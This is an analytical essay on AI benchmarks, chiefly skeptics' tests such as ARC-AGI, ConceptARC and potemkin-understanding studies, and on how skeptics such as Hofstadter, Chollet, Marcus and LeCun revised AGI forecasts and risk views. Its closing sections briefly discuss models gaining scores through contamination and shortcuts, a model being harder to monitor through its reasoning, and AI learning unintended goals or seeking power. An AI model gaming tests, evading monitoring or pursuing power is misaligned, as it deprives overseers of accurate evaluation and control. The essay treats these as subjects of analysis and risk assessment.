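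For books and screenplays, the evidence is thin and mostly negative. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a mid-year check of some forecasts about creative work. One was about whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play and the quality of the acclaimed *Counterfeit Monkey*. The author consulted two AI models, Sol and Fable, and both answered that this had clearly not happened yet. The check relied on the models' opinions rather than a trial, and a text adventure isn't a novel or a screenplay. But a system that can't write a first-rate text adventure would probably also struggle to write a Pulitzer-caliber book.

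The evidence on the remaining four tasks is indirect. Models made very few mistakes on the short text questions in Google's exam, which suggests that they could answer many questions about a novel, but a novel is far longer and the questions must concern things the author left unsaid. Movies add moving pictures and sound, and knowing when to laugh is hard to score. Obituaries and legal briefs each combine a requirement that is easy to check with one that isn't. A system could use software to look up every case in a brief and catch any it had invented before submitting it, but a lawyer would have to judge whether the brief is persuasive.

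We should therefore not count these four as failures. A publisher could lend the judges an unreleased novel, and a newspaper could mix AI obituaries with its own and ask its editors to grade them blind. We would learn more about the ordinary abilities in the bet from tests like these than from another mathematics proof.

### Tasks that most people can't do

Marcus and Brundage described the first four tasks as ones we might expect of ordinary adults, the next two as expert work, and the last four as pushing the limits of the most capable people. Even these descriptions understate the difficulty. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that the obituary must be one the *New York Times* would print, and few adults can write one that good. Experts don't reliably write 10,000-line programs without bugs either. A programmer who averaged one bug per 10,000 lines would succeed about 37 percent of the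 time.

One reader of the announcement complained that tasks 7, 8 and 9 go well beyond AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus responded by pointing to the ten tasks. The consulting firm Forrester then made a similar complaint in September 2026, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which says several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of people.

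This matters because the threshold is eight. Even if AI does all seven of the other tasks, it still needs to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery. Almost nobody can do any of these, but we still consider people generally intelligent.

Brundage knew the tasks when he offered 10-to-1 odds, so the complaint doesn't make the bet unfair. But it does limit what we could conclude if Marcus won. Both men agreed only that doing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system with general intelligence would have to do eight. Such a system could well do fewer, so we would learn little if a system failed the test.

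While Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning, they gave a 96 percent chance that AI would do more than two of the tasks on Marcus's earlier list before 2030. The later deadline explains some of that difference, but the lower threshold and more ordinary tasks surely matter too. If AI could do only tasks 1 to 6 and the proof task by the end of 2027, Brundage would lose with seven out of ten. But those abilities would include at least three of the five tasks in Marcus's 2022 offer to Musk, and Marcus had said three would be enough to call a system AGI.

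## What a pass or a failure shows about ability

People who agree on a model's score often disagree about what the test measured. Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test score supports a claim about an ability. A vocabulary quiz has high construct validity as a measure of vocabulary but much lower validity as a measure of intelligence.

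In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78 percent of the benchmarks came with a definition of the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent came with any evidence of validity, 32 percent with a comparison to people, and 16 percent with error estimates or statistical tests.

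The reviewers used GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems that Apple's researchers later altered, as an example. They judged it a generally valid test of grade school math, although contamination had probably raised scores. They were less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. Many disputes over skeptics' tests involve the same inference, from a model's clear success or failure on a narrow task to a claim about a broad ability.

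### Necessary and sufficient tests

A test is necessary for an ability if every system with the ability passes it, so a failure shows that the ability is missing. A test is sufficient if only systems with the ability pass it, so a pass shows that the ability is present. Passing an eye exam is necessary for a driver's license, for example, but it doesn't show that a person can drive.

Levesque proposed that passing the Winograd schemas was very nearly sufficient to show thinking. Later skeptics were usually more careful. Willison quotes Chollet's statement from December 2024 that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", and Marcus and ARC Prize made similar statements about the tests they discussed. Some readers still took passing a test as sufficient to show the ability. The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* attributes o3's score to suspected training on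 the public puzzles. No such explanation is needed if passing ARC is only necessary for AGI, because o3 could then pass fairly without being AGI. The misreading wasn't entirely the readers' fault, since the test has "AGI" in its name and ARC Prize had sometimes described its results in stronger terms.

High scores on these tests are also probably not necessary for general intelligence. People failed many of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles they tried and left more than half of their attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games unfinished. If ordinary people are generally intelligent, a system can be generally intelligent and still do poorly on both tests.

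### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what a speaker knows (competence) from what the speaker does on a particular occasion (performance). Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same distinction for machines.

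His examples come from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They know that objects fall but can't control their hands well. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky, and he still didn't learn its grammar.

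Firestone recommended three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Research on image recognition programs illustrates the second approach. The programs confidently labeled some meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo", but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

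A test can mislead by passing a model that lacks the ability or by failing one that has it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares these errors to a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety, and argues that researchers studying language models look almost only for the first. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to ignore people's slips while counting those of models. Philosophers call one form of this bias "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* defines as scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. Several studies of altered problems risked this because they assumed that people would do well and did not test them.

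However, anyone can use the distinction to excuse any failure. People who blame an obstacle for a low score should therefore test that explanation by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the score rises.

### Ways a score can mislead

| Problem | Effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | Write new questions of equal difficulty, keep them private and compare scores |
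| Targeted training | Too high | Test a version without the practice, or test the same ability in a different kind of task |
| Unintended shortcut | Too high | Remove or change the suspected cue, or ask for the rule |
| Answer format | Too low | Accept another format, or read the model's probabilities directly |
| Output limit | Too low | Count the tokens a correct answer needs |
| Missing memory | Too low | Restore the missing record and rerun the same model |

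A benchmark can be contaminated in a looser sense even if no question leaks. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers who work on one benchmark for years keep the methods that happen to suit it. Private questions won't reveal this if they resemble the public ones. A different kind of task is a better check, as Inkling 2 Small's very different scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

Melanie Mitchell's newsletter post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that used a blatant shortcut to identify skin cancer in photographs. The presence of a ruler was an important cue for the program, because photos of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Cropping out the rulers would have exposed the problem.

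Format matters most for base models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses tests of whether a model can tell that a character holds a false belief. On such a test, a base model that can't answer in the required form may still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating these probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Researchers can measure these probabilities only when the developer gives them access.

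Output limits made some of Apple's Tower of Hanoi puzzles impossible, and missing memory lowered scores on ARC-AGI-3, but in both cases checks showed that the obstacle explained only some of the failures.

### The rules behind correct grids

In December 2024, Mitchell asked whether o3 grasped the ideas behind ARC puzzles. Her group then investigated this by having models explain their solutions. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles about 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". Each idea has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 grids.

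The researchers tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, giving each model one attempt per grid. The models received the grids as digits or as images, and in some runs they could write and run Python programs. Each answer had to include an output grid and a rule in plain English. For comparison, the researchers used data from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as pictures, built the output grid and explained their rule.

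The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects from a group, and Claude produced it. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number, and remove the first two. This fit the examples, but it counted as unintended because the numbers are arbitrary codes for colors. o3's rule was to remove the smallest shapes, which was incorrect because it didn't fit all the examples. When four people independently classified a sample of rules, pairs agreed 85 percent of the time on average.

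The table gives results at medium effort with Python. The three middle columns divide the correct grids by the kind of rule that came with them. They show text results for the models and picture results for people, leaving out the 19 percent of people's rules that were missing or unclear.

| Solver | Correct grids, text | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
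|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | – | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 73% | – |

The model o3 did not state the intended rule for about 27 percent of the text grids it got right, compared with 9 percent for people. Beger and colleagues report 7 percent for people because they include unclear rules in the total. They concluded that accuracy on text overestimates how well models form humanlike abstractions. On images, accuracy underestimates this ability, because all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

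The grid matched the stated rule in over 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked, though a model may not have used that rule to find its answer. Going by the published percentages, o3's text grid was right about 96 percent of the time when the model stated the intended rule and about 55 percent when it stated an unintended one. Scoring only the grid therefore catches many shortcuts, and scoring more grids per puzzle would catch more.

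The difficulty of producing the answer grid also affects the comparison between o3 and people. On counting puzzles, where the answer is usually a short row or column, o3 scored 80 percent on text and people scored 61 percent. On puzzles about cleaning up stray cells, where the solver has to copy out most of a large grid, o3 scored 47 percent and people scored 89 percent.

The weakest part of the study is that people saw colors while the models saw digits. People given digits might also sort them by size. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, and reply that they are challenging the claim that high scores on digits show humanlike abstraction. That reply is fair, but the study can't show how much of the gap between people and models comes from the difference in format, which is why Firestone would want people to try the digits.

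In a smaller experiment, the same team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79 to 65 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The rules of the puzzles hadn't changed, so the model had probably relied too much on the digits, though it kept most of its score on ARC-AGI-1.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, about the same 16 ideas. The most accurate model solved 63 percent of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids for less than 24 percent of the puzzles. The study tested only models with downloadable weights, so the result doesn't show how the leading commercial models would do.

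### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes models that explain a concept correctly and then misapply it. The name comes from the legendary Potemkin villages, which were only fronts. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

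They begin with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in a consistent way, so one good question exposes the mistake. Formally, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a minimal set for which

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*, for every f that a person might hold

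A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question on a test of that concept correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly in other cases. An exam designed for people is therefore a reliable test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit examples. In a separate test, models judged examples they had written themselves. The table gives ordinary error rates.

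| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| All models tested | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 55 percent for classification, which is twice the models' error rate. They doubled it so that guessing would score 100 percent. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complained that this inflated the numbers. That is reasonable for classification, but the post also halved the rates for writing and editing, which the researchers hadn't doubled.

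The post's better objection is that nobody gave the test to people. Students often memorize a definition they can't use. The researchers wrote that they "have faith" that people who can define a haiku understand it, and they argued from examples that people wouldn't make the models' mistakes. When they required several correct classifications as well as a definition, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This partly answers the worry that a definition alone is too easy, but it doesn't show how people would do.

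The formal definition also makes no allowance for slips. A poet who misjudges one haiku in a thousand has an f that differs from f*, and so misunderstands haikus by this definition. The framework in effect assumes that people's performance matches their competence, and counts every error by a model as a misunderstanding.

DeepSeek's two models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, share a network, which makes them useful to compare. R1 almost never contradicted its own examples, but it was hardly better than V3 at classifying and worse at editing, so self-contradiction can't explain most of R1's errors.

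*PotARCin* applies the same idea to ARC puzzles and 2026 models. A model has to write a program for the rule, judge five examples, create a new one, repair a faulty one, and work backward from an output to an input. On the public training puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid 84 to 89 percent of the time. The five models in the study each passed all five tasks on 21 to 58 percent of those puzzles, and on 1 to 8 percent of 50 newly written ones.

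We would expect much of the drop on the public puzzles just from asking more questions. A model that is right 89 percent of the time on each of five independent tasks will pass all five only 56 percent of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell, who made the test, checked for this using 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed in full. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2 percent of trials that repeated one typical task five times. So on these puzzles, most failures reflect ordinary unreliability, and a smaller share reflect an ability to use a rule in one way but not another.

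They also found that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with its program only 21 percent of the time. They call this direct evidence of potemkin-like failure. But a wrong answer will almost always conflict with a correct program, so this result shows little beyond the fact that the models made errors.

### Whether skeptics move the goalposts

Alexander's complaint that Marcus met each new model with harder questions is a version of the charge that skeptics move the goalposts. According to *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, skeptics usually concede that models do impressive things, then find a simple problem the models fail and draw a general conclusion from the failure.

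The best argument for changing a test after a pass is that the test relied on a guess about what an ability requires, and the pass can show that the guess was wrong, as happened with chess. Simple search programs solved about half of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in 2020. Nobody on either side thinks those programs were intelligent, so that half of the test must have measured something other than intelligence. A skeptic who learned this would be wrong to keep the test unchanged.

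When skeptics respond to a pass by saying the test was flawed, they admit that they underestimated how often a system without the ability would pass. After doing this several times, they should be less confident that current systems will fail the next test. They also need some evidence of the flaw, because the system may have passed because it now has the ability.

Four questions help to tell an honest revision from an evasion:

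1. Did the skeptic describe the flaw before the result, or find evidence of it outside the test?
2. Does the skeptic say which earlier claim was wrong?
3. Does the new position rule anything out, preferably with a task, a score and a date?
4. Do ordinary people meet the new standard?

Chollet's move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 was, overall, a revision, and it does well on most of these questions. He had warned of shortcuts before anyone found them, his numerical prediction about the next test came true, and ordinary people could solve many of the new puzzles. The move does worst on the second question, because he protected part of his earlier claim about language models by guessing that o3 worked differently.

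Bender and Koller's treatment of translation is worse, although they didn't change their criteria after seeing results. They named translation as a possible counterexample to their claim but allowed in advance that it might not require understanding. They gave no way to tell which was the case, so no translation score could count against their claim, which makes the exception as evasive as one added later.

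### The view that no score can show understanding

Some skeptics deny that any test score could show that a language model understands. The strongest argument for this view is that we interpret people's scores using background knowledge that we lack for models. When a student passes an exam, we already know that the student learns and gets confused in much the same ways we do, and the score adds a little to that knowledge. A language model has trained on an enormous number of correct answers, so the same score could come from a very different process, and another test would only give us more of the same kind of evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related argument by van Rooij and Guest, who call AI systems "decoys" because researchers may mistake success at a task for humanlike cognition.

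This view costs its holder more than it may seem to. If a score carries no information about understanding, then

P(pass | understands) = P(pass | does not understand)

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

P(fail | understands) = P(fail | does not understand)

On this view, failures aren't evidence of whether a model understands either, so someone who holds it can't cite GPT-2's advice about the bear, the wrong answers about Alice's brother or the miscounted kiwis to show that models don't understand. Anyone who wants to keep those failures as evidence has to accept that passes are evidence too, even if weak. The view also doesn't help predict what models will be able to do, since a system could lack understanding in this sense and still prove the Riemann hypothesis.

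*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that imitating the steps of thinking through a problem is itself reasoning because it can produce new information. The two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree, so part of their dispute is about what to call the process.

A skeptic who rejects scores can still look for evidence inside the network. Mondorf and colleagues examined how models internally represent their new puzzles. Puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects, clustered together even when their rules were quite different. The models had therefore formed some general categories, but these mostly didn't match the broader ideas the puzzles were meant to test, such as "inside and outside". Someone who thinks that only the inner process matters should say which such findings would count as understanding.

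## How skeptics revised their forecasts and their views on AI risk

Many skeptics had used models' test failures to argue that human-level AI was far away. Some also used them to argue that nobody needed to worry yet about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. As models began to pass the tests, several well-known skeptics moved their forecasts for human-level AI earlier, but fewer changed their minds about risk.

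### Hofstadter's reversal

In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless". About a year later he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had long assumed that machines as intelligent as people were too far off to worry about. Then, one after another, computers did things he had thought were out of reach, such as winning at chess and Go, translating between languages, and giving sensible answers to difficult questions in ordinary English.

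Hofstadter was also surprised by how the new systems work. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he had argued that a mind depends on loops in which a system's representation of itself changes the system. A language model sends signals through its layers in only one direction when it chooses a token. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network, and he attributed this to his own naivety.

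He could have defended the theory by arguing that models do have a loop, which runs through the text. A model reads each token it has written before it chooses the next one, and reasoning models repeat this thousands of times before they answer. He conceded anyway, without exempting any kind of system or asking for a harder test.

Hofstadter also became afraid. He told Kim that AI might conceivably destroy humanity, and that even if it didn't, it might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He still criticized the models' writing. In *The Atlantic* that July, he called GPT-4's attempt to explain in his voice why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach* a "travesty". His forecast was about where such systems were heading, so his criticism of one page doesn't contradict it.

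His change of mind is weak evidence about what GPT-4 could do, because he based it on a general impression of progress rather than a controlled test. But wishful thinking doesn't explain it, since he said the conclusion depressed him.

### Chollet's dates for AGI

François Chollet's forecasts are easier to compare with results because he kept publishing tests and saying when he expected AGI. By AGI, he means a system that learns new skills as efficiently as people do.

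| When | Chollet's forecast for AGI | Results around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before o3 | About ten years away | GPT-4o: 5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| August 2025 | About five years away | o3: 61% on ARC-AGI-1, 3% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| March 2026 | Early 2030s | Best model: 85% on ARC-AGI-2, under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| September 2026 | Sooner than before, year not reported | GPT-6 Astra: 63% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |

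*On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast* summarizes Chollet's position in mid-2024. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, repeatedly asked why the best language model wouldn't saturate ARC within a year. Chollet said this was an empirical question, but he doubted that language models alone could do it and thought existing methods had plateaued. About six months later, o3-preview scored 75.7 percent on ARC.

In an interview in August 2025, Chollet said he had cut his estimate from about ten years to about five. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his reasons. He still thought that making models bigger had failed, because GPT-4.5 scored only about 10 percent on the original test despite its enormous size. But he was impressed by "test-time adaptation", in which a system changes its own state while it works on an unfamiliar problem, and he took o3's score as a sign that this worked.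 In January 2025 he had described the original test as a check for any fluid intelligence at all, so passing it meant only that o3 had some. Going from none to some can still reasonably change a forecast a great deal.

The estimate of the early 2030s appears to come from Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a podcast episode released two days after ARC-AGI-3. It barely differs from Chollet's August 2025 estimate of five years, which pointed to the summer of 2030, even though the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from almost zero to 85 percent in the meantime. Chollet thought the companies had targeted that test, which would explain why the higher scores had little effect on his forecast.

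Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward after Astra, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article based on a report in The Decoder. The Pixel article reports him saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, but it gives no new year for AGI. The factor of two fits one of his earlier predictions. Under a comment by intenex on Hacker News, another user quoted a February 2026 post in which Chollet expected ARC-AGI-3 to be saturated in "about one year". Astra saturated it a little over five months after the benchmark's launch, counting the run in which it kept its own reasoning.

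In the same post, Chollet had warned that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted the test. Around the time of the launch, a member of the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that Chollet would eventually release ARC-AGI-4 and say the companies had gamed ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is planning harder tests, but it called Astra's result a major milestone, and Chollet shortened his forecast. He deserves credit for this, since he could have dismissed the score without contradicting anything he had written.

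Chollet's opinion of the industry's research strategy has held up less well. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated a month after Astra. He complained that language models had drawn attention away from other ideas. But both results that shortened his forecast came from OpenAI. He can answer that o3 and Astra succeeded by adapting and not by sheer size, though OpenAI built this ability on top of language models, the approach he had blamed for the delay.

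He hasn't changed his research priorities. His company, Ndea, is still pursuing his old idea of a neural network that guides a search through possible programs. That can be reasonable even with a shorter forecast, because he may think his approach would learn from less data or cost less to run. But it is no longer plausible that the field needs this design to do well on his tests.

### Other ways of responding

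Hofstadter conceded without reservation. Most skeptics gave up less, and they differ in what they kept.

| Response | Who | What they accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full concession | Hofstadter | Machines may soon surpass human thinking | – |
| Concession for a new kind of system | Chollet, Kambhampati | Reasoning models can adapt or plan to some degree | That bigger base models would have been enough |
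| Acceptance without generality | Marcus, Mitchell, LeCun | The results are real and often impressive | That the ability carries over to open-ended or physical tasks |
| Rejection of tests | Bender | – | That scores are evidence of understanding or general ability |

In 2025, skeptics could limit their concessions to reasoning models because base models still failed the same tests. That distinction is getting harder to apply. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra beat earlier models' official scores on ARC-AGI-3, perhaps because it reasoned in its visible notes. Anyone who says that base models can't do something now has to specify whether a model that reasons in its notes counts as a base model.

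Gary Marcus credits language models with more progress than his reputation suggests. In October 2025 he co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which describes AGI as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent, with GPT-5 getting zero for storing long-term memories. As a co-author, Marcus accepted that language models were about halfway to AGI by the paper's measure and had progressed quickly.

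Marcus didn't use this definition when he disputed Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. His objection, quoted by Forrester, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" was fair. But he then argued from the much harder tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Scoring Astra on the published scale would have answered Huang more directly.

Melanie Mitchell has been less interested in predicting dates. In a keynote at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, she argued that researchers should study AI systems as psychologists study babies and animals, using controlled variations to rule out simpler explanations for a success. She accepts test results as evidence and wants better tests, so new results can change her mind. This approach also means she makes few predictions that could turn out wrong.

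Yann LeCun still holds that language models are the wrong path to human-level AI. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company whose models are meant to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. His claim is mainly about the physical world, so language models' scores in mathematics and grid puzzles don't refute it. A language model that could control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would be stronger evidence against it.

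Emily Bender rejects this kind of testing. In 2021 she and four co-authors, led by Deborah Raji, argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called "AI" a marketing term and described chatbots as machines that extrude text. Part of the 2021 argument is sound, and ARC Prize said something similar about its own games. But a test too narrow to establish general ability can still provide evidence of a narrower one, so the argument doesn't justify ignoring all the scores.

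### What forecasting panels expected

Prominent skeptics might be unusual, so larger groups are a useful comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) about near-term events and threats to humanity. In 2025 the institute checked the near-term answers and reported how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

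| What AI achieved by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The real ratio is much smaller because the same general improvement in language models raised all four results. For the olympiad result alone, the ratio is a little under four.

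In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. That comparison used the risk estimates from 2022, so it doesn't show whether being wrong about the olympiad later made anyone more worried. It does suggest that participants didn't base their risk estimates mainly on expectations about benchmarks.

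The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are not directly comparable to Chollet's forecast of the early 2030s, because slow progress in a single occupation would delay the panel's milestone. The panel also answered in April and May, before Astra and the autumn proofs.

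Individual experts have changed their minds faster, and in both directions. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. Opinion was already swinging back when he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Such quick reversals are a reason to give more weight to forecasters who say which result would change their forecasts.

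### No smarter than a cat

In May 2024 a researcher who had led safety work at OpenAI resigned and warned that the world urgently needed to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that researchers would first need a hint of how to design a system "smarter than a house cat". He thought no AI system could remember, plan, or understand how objects behave nearly as well as a cat. He has compared worrying about superintelligence to demanding safe jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had built a jet engine.

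The argument is that the failures show the dangerous kind of AI doesn't exist yet, and that nobody can usefully work on making it safe until it does. The first claim was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now. No test has shown that a language model knows as much as a cat about jumping onto a shelf, but a system doesn't need that knowledge to find flaws in software, carry out a long plan or work out how an unfamiliar environment responds. These are the abilities that matter most in scenarios where people lose control of AI.

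The second step depends on having enough warning. Jet engines took years to go from the laboratory to passenger service, so engineers could learn from accidents during that time. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1 percent to over 60 percent in less than six months. If a safety method takes three years to develop, researchers who wait for high test scores before they begin will start too late. LeCun could correctly reply that doing well on one benchmark isn't the same as having dangerous abilities, but then low benchmark scores should not have reassured him either.

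The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* similarly used that result in 2025 as evidence against AGI arriving soon. A related argument was that only a system that learns as flexibly as a person could take over the world, and that no existing system did. By November 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8 percent. People who were reassured by the 3 percent score should now be more concerned, unless they can explain why only the low score counts as evidence.

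LeCun has a separate argument about AI risk that test scores can't settle. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which people have because they evolved as social animals. They argued that machines would have the goals their designers gave them. Critics answer that designers train a language model on examples and rewards instead of writing its goals directly, so they can't be sure what goals it has learned. They add that a system could seek power without any instinct for it, because power is useful for almost any goal.

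In a 2019 essay for *The New York Times*, Mitchell doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see that its methods would horrify the people who set its task. This is a good objection to stories about a machine that misunderstands an instruction, but it doesn't cover a machine that understands what people want and has learned to pursue something else.

### Fearing systems that don't work

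Marcus thought AI reasoned poorly, but he still considered it a risk. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, while still arguing that such models didn't understand the world. In an essay that month, he distinguished between the risks of AGI and those of mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used. That May, he told a US Senate committee that AI needed independent oversight. He has also warned about disinformation, bad medical advice and companies that face few consequences for either.

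On this view, a failed test is a reason for more concern, since a system that makes unpredictable mistakes is dangerous wherever people rely on it. Rising scores should be good news only if use doesn't grow faster than reliability. An AI that gets 10 percent of a million tasks wrong makes 100,000 mistakes. One that gets 1 percent of 100 million tasks wrong makes a million, and people who have come to trust it will catch fewer of them.

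On the day Astra was released, Marcus raised a new kind of concern. He wrote that the model seemed less monitorable than earlier ones, meaning that people would find it harder to detect bad behavior by watching how it reasons. He also noted reports that it was easier to align, though he said he didn't know why, and he doubted that the world was ready for the risks. His concern had shifted from systems that fail to one that succeeds in ways outsiders can't inspect, but this didn't require him to withdraw anything he had said since 2023.

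In 2025, Marcus wrote that he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. His main reason was the conduct of Elon Musk, who controls a leading AI company, rather than any benchmark result.

Bender draws the opposite lesson from similar premises. She and her coauthors on the "stochastic parrots" paper responded to the pause letter by saying that it focused on imaginary future minds while companies were exploiting workers and spreading biased systems. She thinks predictions of doom and utopia both advertise the product. But a prediction that helps to sell a product can still be true, and a system could cause great harm without having a mind in her sense.

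### What a score can't tell anyone about risk

For misalignment to lead to a catastrophe, a system has to be capable of causing one, have aims that lead it to do so, and get the opportunity. So

P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(harmful aims | capable) × P(opportunity | capable and harmful aims)

Test scores bear mostly on the first factor. Suppose that test results convince two observers to raise it from 0.1 to 0.9. One thinks the other two factors multiply to 0.02, so that observer's estimate goes from 0.2 to 1.8 percent. The other puts their product at 0.3 and goes from 3 to 27 percent. Both estimates rise ninefold, but they still differ by a factor of 15. This is one way a panel could be badly wrong about the olympiad and still have good reasons for a low estimate of risk, as long as it hadn't relied only on the first factor.

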